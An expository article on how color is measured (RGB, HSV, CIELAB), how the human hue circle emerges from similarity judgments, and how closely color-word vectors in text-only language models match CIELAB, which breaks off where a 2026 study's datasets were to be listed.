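# Color in text-only language models: how closely the geometry of color words matches the human hue circle

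## Color spaces, color words and the vectors that stand for them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict words from the words around them. To do this, it turns each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Color words are good for testing how well these similarities match something outside language, because color scientists have measured how close or far apart people perceive colors to be. A researcher can compare the distances between the vectors for *red*, *orange* and *blue* with the perceived distances between the colors. In models that learned from text alone, the two sets of distances partly agree.

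### Three numbers for a color

Hue is what distinguishes red, yellow, green and blue. Lightness runs from black to white. Saturation is how far a color is from gray. A ripe tomato and a dusty brick can have nearly the same hue, but the tomato is more saturated. Three numbers are enough to describe a color because the human eye has three kinds of cones, its color-sensitive cells. Two lights look alike if each kind of cone responds equally to both, even if the lights contain different wavelengths.

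Hue is unusual in having no endpoints. The CSS Working Group's *CSS Color Module Level 4*, the draft standard for colors on web pages, represents hue as an angle on a circle of rainbow colors, with purple filling the gap between violet and red. Gray has no hue, so any angle can be assigned to it. Perceived hues are not evenly spaced on a perfect circle, but they still form a closed loop.

Screens mix colors from red, green and blue light, so a computer usually stores a color as three amounts (RGB), each from 0 to 255. A hex code writes the same amounts in base sixteen, with two characters for each. For example, #9B081A is a dark red with 155 units of red (9B), 8 of green (08) and 26 of blue (1A). The notation covers about 17 million colors, but equal numerical changes in RGB do not look equally large.

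HSV and HSL convert the RGB numbers into a hue angle, a saturation and a third number, which is lightness in HSL and "value", the largest of the three RGB amounts, in HSV. They are easier to work with than RGB, but they are still based on how screens produce color rather than how people see it. Pure blue and pure yellow both have the maximum value in HSV and a lightness of 50% in HSL, although, as the CSS Working Group points out, blue looks much darker. Equal differences in hue angle can also look unequal. Two fully saturated blues at 220° and 250° look fairly similar, while a yellow at 50° and a yellow-green at 80°, also 30° apart, look very different.

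CIELAB is an attempt to do better. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for the measurement of light and color, introduced it in 1976. The reason, according to ISO/CIE (2019), was that equal distances in the older color spaces did not correspond to equally perceptible differences. The calculation starts from X, Y and Z, three measurements of a light that reflect the response of an average eye; Y is the luminance, roughly the amount of visible light. One divides each by the corresponding value for a reference white (Xₙ, Yₙ, Zₙ) and then applies the formulas that CIE (2020) publishes:

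L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Here f(t) is the cube root of t, except when t is at most (6/29)³, or about 0.009, where f(t) = (841/108)t + 4/29. The cube root approximates the way the eye compresses differences in light. A surface that reflects 18% as much light as white has L* ≈ 49.5, about halfway between black (0) and white (100), and looks middle gray. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b* axis from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Grays have zero for both.

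Hue and saturation follow from a* and b* if one treats them as a position on a map with gray at the center. The distance from the center is the chroma, CIELAB's counterpart to saturation, and the direction is the hue angle:

C* = √((a*)² + (b*)²)

h = atan2(b*, a*)

The function atan2 is an arctangent that accounts for the signs of both its inputs. CIE's own definition uses the plain arctan(b*/a*), which does not. Without a correction for the signs, this formula gives pure yellow and pure blue similar angles, about −80° and −59°, although their true angles of 100° and 301° are almost opposite.

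The color difference, ΔE, is in its simplest form the straight-line distance between two points in the space:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) cites a ΔE of about 2.3 as just noticeable under controlled conditions. The developers of Colour, a software library for color science, use the same threshold and add that an observer sees two different colors when ΔE is above 5.

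| Color | Hex code | HSV hue | L* | Chroma C* | Hue angle h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | #FF0000 | 0° | 54.3 | 106.8 | 40.9° |
| orange | #FFA500 | 39° | 75.6 | 83.8 | 70.8° |
| yellow | #FFFF00 | 60° | 97.6 | 94.7 | 99.6° |
| blue | #0000FF | 240° | 29.6 | 131.2 | 301.4° |

The rows for yellow and blue use CIELAB coordinates from the CSS Working Group. The rows for red and orange use coordinates calculated from their hex codes with the same conversion. By the ΔE formula, this red and this orange are about 58 units apart, the red and the blue about 184, and the orange and the blue about 201.

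Those distances are far larger than 2.3, which is a problem for studying color words because straight-line distance in CIELAB is a reliable guide only to small differences. It becomes a poor guide beyond about 10 units, and the colors named by common English words are mostly much further apart than that. The space also has local faults. A strong blue turns visibly purple as its chroma falls at a constant hue angle, and differences in chroma between very saturated colors come out too large. Later versions of ΔE correct some of this, but studies differ in which version they use. CIE itself calls the space only "approximately uniform", and Loyola and colleagues treat it as a proxy for human judgments of similarity, which seems right.

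### From colors to color words

A word such as *red* covers a region of colors, so it has no obvious coordinates. The web standard assigns each of its named colors a single value, such as #FFA500 for *orange*, but the list is a product of decades of software convention and doesn't always match ordinary usage. The CSS Working Group acknowledges that its "darkgray" is lighter than its "gray" and its "lightpink" is darker than its "pink". To find out what speakers mean by a word, researchers show people colors and ask them to name what they see.

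The usual samples are Munsell chips, which are standardized color samples ordered by hue, lightness and chroma. Many studies use the same chart of 330 chips. *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces naming experiments of this kind back to the 1950s. In the best-known one, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared many languages and proposed a universal set of eleven basic color categories. English has a basic term for each: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, purple, pink and gray. Among other criteria, a basic term must be a single word and must not be the name of an object. *Orange* fits the second criterion poorly because it also names a fruit.

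Mylonas and colleagues object that the criteria for basic color terms do not apply equally well to every language, and that basicness now looks more like a matter of degree. Languages also divide color space differently. Greek has two basic words for what English calls *blue*, one for light blue and one for dark, while the Himba of Namibia use a single word, *serandu*, for both red and pink.

The color names researchers collect depend heavily on how they ask. Researchers constrained the answers in the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages, whereas free naming lets people answer as they like. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic XKCD, collected millions of free-naming answers online.

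Free naming gives a color word its position in CIELAB. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used the Color Lexicon of American English, for which 51 people gave each of the 330 chips a one-word name. Their 16,830 answers contained 122 different terms. The position of *violet* is its centroid, the point found by averaging the L*, a* and b* values of the chips that people called violet. To compare distances, Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common words and dropped those used fewer than 100 times, including *seafoam*, *dew* and *puke*.

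A centroid discards the size and shape of the region it summarizes, and it pulls broad categories toward gray. Two chips with a chroma of 60, at hue angles of 120° and 180°, average to a point at 150° with a chroma of 52. So when people apply a word to a wide range of hues, as they do *green*, its centroid has a lower chroma than its chips have on average.

### From color words to vectors

The simplest vector for a word is a static embedding, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Abdou and colleagues took theirs from fastText, a method that learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it. The training text came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If people write *crimson* and *scarlet* near the same words (robes, blood, lipstick), the two vectors end up close together. How the colors look affects the vectors only by influencing which words people write near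 the color names.

Newer language models produce many vectors for the same word. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. This is layer 0, and its vectors are still static. Each later layer recomputes every token's vector using other tokens in the text, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden states to predict words. In the models that Loyola and colleagues studied, each vector has 2,048 to 3,584 numbers. These models have between 26 and 42 layers, so *red* has dozens of vectors in every sentence where it appears.

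Which tokens can affect a word's hidden state depends on the model. BERT, one of the three models in the study by Abdou and colleagues, uses the words on both sides. Loyola and colleagues chose causal models, in which a hidden state depends only on the token itself and those before it. In "a red skirt", the word *skirt* therefore can't affect a causal model's hidden state for *red*.

Researchers have to decide which layer to examine and what text to put around the color word. Abdou and colleagues tried the word alone, random sentences from Common Crawl that contained it, and sentences built from templates, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", with many different objects in place of the skirt. For both kinds of sentence, they averaged the hidden states over all the contexts. In random sentences, the surrounding words vary with the color, so *red* appears with words such as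 "wine" and "flag", whereas the templates give every color word the same surroundings. The word alone has no context, and a model trained on running text has probably never processed a color word by itself. Loyola and colleagues nonetheless used color descriptions without a surrounding sentence, some of them longer than one word ("dark green"), and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each description.

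Once color words have both positions in CIELAB and vectors from a language model, we can compare the two arrangements. None of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state is simply L*, a* or b*, so many comparisons use the distances between words, for which several alignment scores exist. A match is puzzling because a text-only model receives no light or color samples, yet it may place *red* nearer to *orange* than to *blue*, as CIELAB does. Abdou and colleagues found such a match for *violet*. In both CIELAB and BERT, its nearest neighbors included *purple*, *lavender*, *pink* and *orange*, and its farthest included *aqua*, *olive*, *black* and *gray*. Any such agreement has to come from the text, most of which was written by people with color vision.

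Not all the models in these studies are strictly text-only. One of the six models that Loyola and colleagues studied, PaliGemma2, also learned from images, so its results are not evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. They included it to see whether images change the geometry. Mylonas and colleagues tested color translation on Claude, a commercial model family that accepts images as well as text. BERT and fastText are strictly text-only.

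Text-only training data can contain color measurements. The web standard's table of color names and RGB values is text, and so is the code of web pages that use hex codes. Training data that pair *orange* with #FFA500 give a model information about the color that ordinary prose does not contain.

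## How symmetric the human hue circle is

Psychologists recovered the hue circle from people's judgments of how similar colors look, so it does not depend on CIELAB. Those judgments support a closed loop of hues that is less symmetric than a perfect circle. A language model that placed its color words in a perfect circle would therefore depart from human color perception.

### The circle in similarity judgments

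The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published the classic data in 1954. Thirty-one people compared 14 colors with wavelengths from 434 nanometers (bluish purple) to 674 nanometers (red). They rated the similarity of every pair on a five-point scale, which ran from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical), according to RDocumentation, a site of manuals for statistical software. Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, reprint the average ratings as dissimilarities, from 0 for identical colors to 1 for completely different ones.

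The violet at 434 nanometers differs by only 0.14 from its neighbor at 445, but by 0.94 from a green at 504 and 0.98 from a yellow at 584. The difference then falls to 0.91 at 610 and 0.84 at 674, so the red at the far end of the spectrum looks a little more like violet than yellow does, although its wavelength is farther away. This pattern can fit points on a loop but not points on a straight line.

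Multidimensional scaling turns a table of this kind into a map. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, and a program moves points around until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. In the basic version, which Groenen and van de Velden describe, the program minimizes

σ² = Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where δᵢⱼ is the rated dissimilarity of colors i and j, dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs (91 of them for 14 colors). In two dimensions, Ekman's colors form a circle. Only the distances have meaning, so one can turn the map or mirror it without changing the result.

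A dissimilarity rating of 0.8 need not mean twice the perceived difference of a rating of 0.4. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, addressed this by using little more than the order of the ratings. The method assumes only that a fixed but unknown monotonic function relates similarity to distance, with more similar pairs closer together. To test it, Shepard took known arrangements of points, distorted the distances between them in various ways, and checked that the method recovered the original arrangement each time. Shepard then applied it to similarity data from real experiments.

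The precaution matters for Ekman's colors. When Groenen and van de Velden used the ratings' numerical values, the map made the small differences too small and the large ones too large. The fit improved when they used only the order of the ratings, probably because the ratings bunch up near the top of the scale. Of the 91 averages, 47 are 0.90 or higher, which leaves people little room to show how different two very dissimilar colors are. Such a ceiling can bend a straight sequence into a horseshoe on the map, so the curve alone would be weak evidence for a loop. The drop from 0.98 to 0.84 is better evidence, because a ceiling would not produce it.

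People can also produce the circle from words. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper had adults rank all pairs of nine named hues by similarity. Working from only the names, everyone with any color vision, including the color-blind participants, gave rankings that formed a circle after scaling. When the color-blind participants saw the colors, their circle collapsed along the red-green dimension. They apparently knew relations between red and green that they could not see, and language is a plausible source of that knowledge. Language was not enough for participants blind from birth, whose rankings all fell outside the range of people with normal color vision.

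### Order, closure, spacing and rotation

A circle on a map can have several properties, and a model might reproduce some of them without the others. The weakest is order, which requires only that the hues come in the right sequence. Closure also requires the sequence to return to its start, so that the difference from red first grows and then shrinks as one moves around the circle. Equal spacing means that all neighboring hues are the same distance apart. Rotation invariance is stricter still, because it requires the difference between any two hues to depend only on how many places apart they are around the circle. For n hues numbered in order, the difference between hues i and j must be a function of (i − j) modulo n, so moving every hue the same number of places around the circle leaves the table of differences unchanged.

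Four hues are enough to tell the properties apart. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie at equal intervals on a line, or at the corners of a rectangle, a rhombus or a square:

| Arrangement | Red–yellow | Yellow–green | Green–blue | Blue–red | Red–green | Yellow–blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| rectangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| rhombus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
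| square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The line has the hues in the right order but doesn't close into a loop, since blue is the hue farthest from red. The rectangle closes, but some neighboring hues are twice as far apart as others. The rhombus spaces neighbors equally, but red and green are 1.6 apart while yellow and blue are 1.2 apart, so moving every hue one place around changes the distances between opposite hues. Only the square keeps every distance the same after that move, a property called rotation invariance. This property matters for explaining the circle in language models because word statistics that have it would be enough to produce one.

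Ekman's colors are in the right order and form a loosely closed circle. The difference between red and violet is 0.84, larger than any between neighboring wavelengths. Purples would fill this gap, but the set has none because no single wavelength produces purple. The spacing is uneven, with neighbors between 0.14 and 0.67 apart, and wavelength predicts it poorly. The colors at 445 and 465 nanometers differ by 0.50, while those at 628 and 651 nanometers differ by only 0.15.

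However, uneven spacing in an experiment depends partly on which hues the experimenter chose. Ekman could have picked other wavelengths, and a researcher with a continuous range of hues can always pick samples so that neighbors look equally different. Researchers can't do this with color words, because they don't choose which hues have common names in a language.

Ekman's data look quite symmetric on the separate question of whether similarity depends on angle alone. Voteview's *The Color Circle*, which takes its figures from a textbook on scaling, gives a misfit ("stress") of 0.0316 for an unconstrained map and 0.0374 for one weakly constrained toward an exact circle. This small increase suggests that the lights lie almost on a circle, though at uneven intervals. But half of the ratings are close to the ceiling, so the data are not a sharp test for hues on opposite sides.

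### Six screen colors in CIELAB

The colors that people name differ in more than hue, and this breaks the symmetry much more visibly. One example is the three primaries of sRGB, the standard color space for screens, and the three secondaries made by mixing two primaries at full strength. These six colors are exactly 60° apart in HSV. The table below shows their CIELAB values, converted from their hex codes. The last column is the straight-line distance to the color in the next row, or back to red for magenta.

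| Color | HSV hue | L* | Chroma C* | Hue angle h | Distance to next color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0° | 53.2 | 104.6 | 40° | 114 |
| yellow | 60° | 97.1 | 96.9 | 103° | 66 |
| green | 120° | 87.7 | 119.8 | 136° | 105 |
| cyan | 180° | 91.1 | 50.1 | 196° | 169 |
| blue | 240° | 32.3 | 133.8 | 306° | 58 |
| magenta | 300° | 60.3 | 115.5 | 328° | 130 |

(The calculation uses the screen's own white, D65, as the reference. The CSS Working Group's coordinates for yellow and blue use a warmer white, D50, which shifts the hue angles by up to about 5°.)

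The six colors fall in the right order and form a closed loop, but the gaps in hue angle range from 22° between blue and magenta to 110° between cyan and blue. Lightness falls from 97 for yellow to 32 for blue, and cyan has less than half the chroma of blue. As a result, the color farthest from cyan is its neighbor blue, at 169 units, while red, on the opposite side of the HSV circle, is 156 units away. Rotation invariance also fails, since it would make the three pairs of opposites equally far apart. Yellow and blue are about 235 units apart, as are green and magenta, but red and cyan are 156 apart.

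The vivid screen colors are asymmetric because they differ in lightness and chroma. The distance formula doesn't contribute, since rotating CIELAB around its L* axis leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. Six muted colors with an L* of 70, a chroma of 30 and hue angles 60° apart would therefore have all four properties, with 30 units between neighbors and 60 between opposites. Some of the differences in lightness and chroma come from how screens are engineered, but some come from how people use color words. People seldom call a dark color *yellow* and are more likely to call it *brown* or *olive*.

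### Palmer on undetectable changes of color

Philosophers have asked about the symmetries of color for a different reason. John Locke raised the possibility that the same object might look blue to one person and yellow to another without either finding out, since both would have learned the same words. For the difference to stay hidden, the swap has to be a symmetry of color space, meaning that it preserves every relation among the colors that could show up in behavior, such as which of two is lighter or which two are most alike. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined which rotations and reflections meet that condition.

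Palmer argued that reversing the rainbow, the literal version of Locke's idea, does not preserve lightness, because it puts yellow roughly where blue was. A person with reversed colors would call a lemon yellow, as everyone does, but judge it darker than a blueberry. Rotating the hue circle doesn't preserve lightness either. The lightness values of red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta on a screen are 53, 97, 88, 91, 32 and 60, and no rotation short of a full turn maps that sequence onto itself.

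Three transformations come closer to being symmetries. One exchanges red with green and leaves yellow, blue, black and white unchanged. Another exchanges yellow with blue and black with white, so that light yellow and dark blue trade places. The third does both. Whether anyone would notice these changes depends, in Palmer's analysis, on whether certain color categories count as part of the structure. The basic color terms of English suggest that these categories would make the changes detectable. Exchanging red with green turns orange, which lies between red and yellow, into a yellow-green, and purple into a blue-green. English has basic terms for orange and purple but not for the colors that replace them. Exchanging yellow with blue and black with white turns pink, a light red, into dark red, and brown, a dark orange, into a light purple, and English has no basic terms for these replacements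 either.

Lightness seems to me the firmer of the two grounds.

 Basic terms differ from language to language, whereas the lightness of yellow does not depend on what anyone calls it.

Palmer's critics mostly disputed what follows from the asymmetries, not the asymmetries themselves. Their target was functionalism, the view that an experience is defined entirely by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999), a commentary published with Palmer's article, objects that many nontrivial transformations survive Palmer's constraints, and that functionalists cannot rely on those constraints because they reflect how human visual systems happen to be built. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) goes further, with a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colors is logically possible, whether or not color space has symmetries.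 Both replies concern what experience could be like. A comparison between people and language models concerns only the relations among colors, so a model's color geometry would still have to match the uneven lightness of the hues.

The unevenness of the hue circle could also help identify colors from their similarities alone. If the circle were perfectly symmetric, every rotation would fit equally well, so there would be no way to tell which point was red. An uneven loop could in principle fit in only one position, though CIELAB itself has failed to line up with human similarity judgments when researchers removed the labels.

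### Where CIELAB falls short

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, found that CIELAB's errors with large color differences have a cause that no adjustment of the coordinates can remove. Since the nineteenth century, color scientists had mostly assumed that color space is Riemannian, which means that the distance between two colors is the length of the shortest path between them. If B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the two parts must then add up to the whole:

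d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Bujack and colleagues found that people see a large color difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up, an effect known as diminishing returns. This effect is separate from the shape of the hue circle. A straight line between two points on a circle is shorter than the route around the edge, but diminishing returns appear along the shortest path itself.

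The 2022 experiment tested only differences in lightness. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) extended it to two lines that cross CIELAB at a constant L* of 70, green to pink and blue to orange. The 755 participants saw sets of three colors from a line and judged which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. Diminishing returns appeared on both lines but to different degrees, so a correction fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well.

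That second finding matters for comparisons with language models. Abdou and colleagues converted each CIELAB distance d into a similarity, exp(−0.001 × d²), assuming that colors beyond some distance apart look entirely different. A distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.90, 50 gives 0.08, and 100 gives almost zero. But they then scored the match with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the similarities, and the conversion leaves that order unchanged. Because the strength of diminishing returns varies across color space, CIELAB may put some pairs of color words in the wrong order, which ranking cannot correct. If the effect were the same everywhere, it too would leave the order unchanged.

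*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* compared people's sensitivity to barely visible, small and large color differences at many hue angles. Between 90° and 270°, sensitivity to barely visible differences and sensitivity to larger ones followed roughly opposite trends. A ring of hues spaced equally for one size of difference would therefore be spaced unevenly for another.

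Some researchers also doubt that distance is the right model. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recall the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgments violate the axioms any distance must satisfy. One axiom is that A is as far from B as B is from A, which Ekman's table cannot test because it has a single number for each pair. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, complain that researchers often build geometries from similarity judgments but almost never check whether the judgments support them. To check, they had observers set the perceived midpoint between two colors. Euclidean distance works for barely visible differences within a small neighborhood, as *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* confirms with new measurements. The same paper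 cites evidence that it fails for larger differences, because a color equally distant from two others does not always look equally similar to both.

Some of the irregularity may come from the coordinates. Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2021), in *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries*, measured the smallest color differences that each of seven observers could detect and used them to build separate coordinates for each person. In those coordinates, the effect of a colored surround on how a color looks followed a simple symmetric law that does not hold in the usual coordinates. However, they measured along only two axes at constant luminance, and only three observers completed both. Even in better coordinates, yellow and blue would still differ in lightness. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* notes that color science still has no generally accepted measure of perceived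 difference.

Only six of the eleven basic English color terms name parts of the hue circle: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. Black, white and gray lie on the axis through its middle. Brown lies below orange because it is darker, and pink lies above red because it is lighter. The human standard for a language model is therefore an ordered, closed and uneven loop inside a color solid, with the other color words off the loop. The loop is highest at yellow and lowest at blue.

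## Matching color-word vectors to CIELAB

Researchers score how closely the arrangement of color words in a model's vectors matches the arrangement of the same words in CIELAB. Three common methods are representational similarity analysis, linear probes and centered kernel alignment. They measure different things, so the same vectors can score poorly on one and well on another. None of them tests whether the hues close into a loop or whether the loop stays the same after a rotation.

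### Ranking the neighbors of each word

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise similarities without aligning the spaces they come from. For each color word, the researcher ranks the other color words by their similarity to it, once in CIELAB and once in the model. Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree.

Kendall's τ measures how closely a model's ranking of colors by distance from a given color matches CIELAB's. It is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In CIELAB, pure orange is 58 units from pure red, yellow is 108 and blue is 184. If a model ranks yellow closest to red, then orange, then blue, its ranking matches CIELAB in placing orange and yellow closer than blue, but reverses orange and yellow. Two of the three pairs match, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.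 Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1.

Abdou and colleagues averaged this score over their 18 color words. They tested three text-only models. BERT is trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence, RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, and ELECTRA is trained to spot words that another network has swapped in. They tested each model with the three kinds of context described earlier: the word alone, random sentences and templates.

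The best average τ was about 0.33. Ranking the 17 other words for each color word involves 136 pairwise comparisons. At a τ of 0.33, the vectors and CIELAB agree on about 90 of these, compared with 68 by chance. The match was statistically significant but far from exact. Static fastText vectors reached 0.23, or agreement on about 84 comparisons, so simple co-occurrence (which words people write near each other) already gives about 70% of the best score. Alignment also rose with model size.

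We can infer little about the shape of the arrangement from a τ of 0.33. Suppose the correct answer is an even circle of six hues, and a model puts them at equal intervals on a straight line, with red and purple at opposite ends. The average τ, corrected for ties, is then 0.57, well above what the language models reached, even though the arrangement has no loop. The average also doesn't show that the two hues in the middle of the line score 1 while the two at the ends score 0. RSA is no better as a test of rotation invariance, because the loop in CIELAB is uneven and a perfectly symmetric ring of color words would therefore score below the maximum.

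### Reading coordinates out of the vectors

A linear probe asks whether a simple formula can compute a color's L*, a* and b* from the model's vector. The formula multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, with separate weights for each of the three coordinates. To find the weights, Abdou and colleagues minimized

‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁

where each row of X is a vector, the matching row of Y holds the CIELAB coordinates, and W holds the weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which pushes the probe to ignore dimensions that don't help.

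They fitted the probe to Munsell chips. The model has vectors only for words, so they gave each chip an average of word vectors, weighted by how many people used each word for it. If 60% of people call a chip *green* and 40% call it *teal*, its vector is 0.6 times the vector for *green* plus 0.4 times the vector for *teal*.

With hundreds of weights for each coordinate, a probe can fit accidental patterns. As a control, the researchers shuffled the CIELAB values among the chips and fitted the probe again. Selectivity is the share of variation the probe explains with the true values minus the share it explains with the shuffled ones. It was between about 0.72 and 0.78, which seems like a much better match than a τ of 0.33.

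Both results can be true of the same vectors. Imagine vectors of only two numbers, one for color and one for how often the word refers to a fruit:

| Word | Color | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 5 |
| blue | 3 | 0 |

By color alone, red is closest to orange. But the full distance from red to orange is 5.1, compared with 3 from red to blue, because the fruit sense of *orange* moves it away from both words. The average τ over the three words is −0.33. A probe still gets a perfect score by putting all its weight on the first number. RSA weights each dimension by how much the words differ on it, whereas a probe can use only the dimensions it needs. A weak τ with a strong probe score suggests that color is in the vectors and easy to read out, but accounts for a small part of the differences between color words.

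There is a less flattering explanation for some of the probe's success, which is that the color information comes from the people who named the chips. Because the probe is linear, its prediction for a chip is the same weighted average of its predictions for the words:

prediction for chip i = Σₜ p(t | i) · (prediction for word t)

Here p(t | i) is the share of people who used word t for chip i. The data have only 122 terms and the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the probe can map each word to almost any position. If it maps each word near the middle of the chips that people gave that name, its predictions for most chips will be roughly right. Random vectors, one per word, would fit nearly as well. The control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling values among the chips also destroys the tendency of similar chips to have similar names. Random vectors would therefore fit the shuffled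 values poorly and still have high selectivity.

A harder test would leave whole words out of the fitting and then predict where they lie in CIELAB. Random vectors would fail it, since the positions of *green* and *blue* would not help predict that of *teal*. The τ of 0.33 seems better evidence of geometry in the models than the larger probe score, because calculating it involves no fitted weights.

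A probe also can't show whether the color words form a closed loop in the model's vectors. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are words, a researcher can usually fit a probe that arranges the words in a circle, a line or any other chosen shape.

### The color maps of the Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) avoided regression in their own color test because, they said, it distorts distances and easily overfits with only 20 samples. They argue that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they took the better match of larger models in the earlier study as a sign of this convergence.

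The study used the same naming data and filter as Abdou and colleagues but ended up with 20 words instead of 18. For each word, the researchers wrote three plain sentences, such as "This color is red". They avoided the earlier templates because those name objects, and an object's typical color may affect the vector. The vectors came from two text models, RoBERTa and SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa trained further to produce vectors for whole sentences.

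Multidimensional scaling then turned the distances between the vectors into a three-dimensional map. The researchers ran it 1,000 times and kept the best fit. They rotated, shifted, resized and, if necessary, mirrored the map to match CIELAB as closely as possible. These adjustments preserve the relative distances within the map, so this method cannot force the words into CIELAB's shape as a probe can.

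They built a further map from photographs, with no language involved. From the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart, and measured how much more often two colors occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(A, B) = log [ P(A, B) / (P(A) P(B)) ]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is zero if the colors occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Treating high values as short distances again gave a map resembling CIELAB. Huh and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence in text and co-occurrence in images recover roughly the same perceptual arrangement.

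Huh and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and gave no score, so it is unclear whether their maps match CIELAB better than a τ of 0.33 would suggest. They also acknowledge that their theoretical argument for convergence holds strictly only when each observation corresponds to exactly one state of the world. Color words fit this condition poorly, since people use *green* for many different colors.

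The broader hypothesis has since lost some of its support. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores by comparing them with scores from randomly re-paired data, and most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity disappeared. Image and text models still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models weakens when the comparison uses far more than the original 1,024 image–caption pairs.

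Neither result concerns color words directly. But if only neighbor relations carry over from the world to the vectors, a model could still have a kind of hue circle. A list of each hue's two nearest neighbors is enough to order the hues in a closed loop but not to space them correctly, so it would not produce an isometry with CIELAB.

### Abstract and subjective descriptions

The color names discussed so far have been single common words. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tested names of up to five words, such as "mysterious skyscape". They used 953,522 pairs of a color and an English name from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a color.

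They scored each name for subjectivity and concreteness, using existing word ratings and a rule-based program. "Red pine brown" gets 4.3 out of 5 for concreteness and "mysterious skyscape" gets 1.9. They measured alignment separately for names with different scores, using RSA, a linear probe, and an optimal transport method that looks for the matching of names to colors that best preserves the similarities within each set.

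Alignment was low for BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, T5, and it fell as subjectivity rose. The fastText vectors again did well by comparison. Whether a name contained a color word made surprisingly little difference: the average probe score with BERT was 0.401 for names that had one and 0.381 for names that did not. (In the researchers' later work with a different score and different models, basic color terms mattered much more.)

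Mixing themes lowered alignment. Within a cluster of yellows, the researchers picked out names related to taxis, the sun and bananas. Alignment was 0.529, 0.811 and 0.737 for the three groups separately, but 0.453 for all three combined. This is consistent with the fruit example. Names about the sun differ mainly in details that may track the shade, whereas the difference between a taxi and a banana is large in the vectors but has little to do with which yellow is meant.

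The same models did well on a task that involves no color coordinates. After seeing several worked examples, they filled in the missing comparative in a sentence about two color names, choosing from 81 options such as "darker" and "lighter". In several cases the correct word was the model's first choice, even for very subjective names. For the yellows, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.68 and 0.88. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models represent relations between colors that do not translate into color space. Some of the success could also come from easier cues, since a few comparatives are far more common than the rest and the word "dark" in a color name is a strong clue.

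Low alignment for imaginative names need not be a failing of the models, because the names themselves often do not determine a color. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put a limit on what anyone could recover from the words. If M is the meaning the speaker intends (here a particular shade), U the words and C the context, then the uncertainty that remains after reading the words is

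H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who was there. The second is uncertainty that the context would have resolved. From this they derive a ceiling on how often any decoder can get within a given distance of the intended color, whatever model supplies its vectors. The ceiling can be far higher than the best achievable rate. If a name leaves 16 of the 330 Munsell chips equally likely, the best guesser is right about 6% of the time, but the theorem rules out only success rates above about 63%. The theorem still shows that a perfect match between names and shades is the wrong standard for longer descriptions.

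### Centered kernel alignment

In October 2026, Loyola and colleagues returned to the subject with newer models and looked at every layer. Besides the image-trained PaliGemma2, they tested Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The colors came from three datasets:

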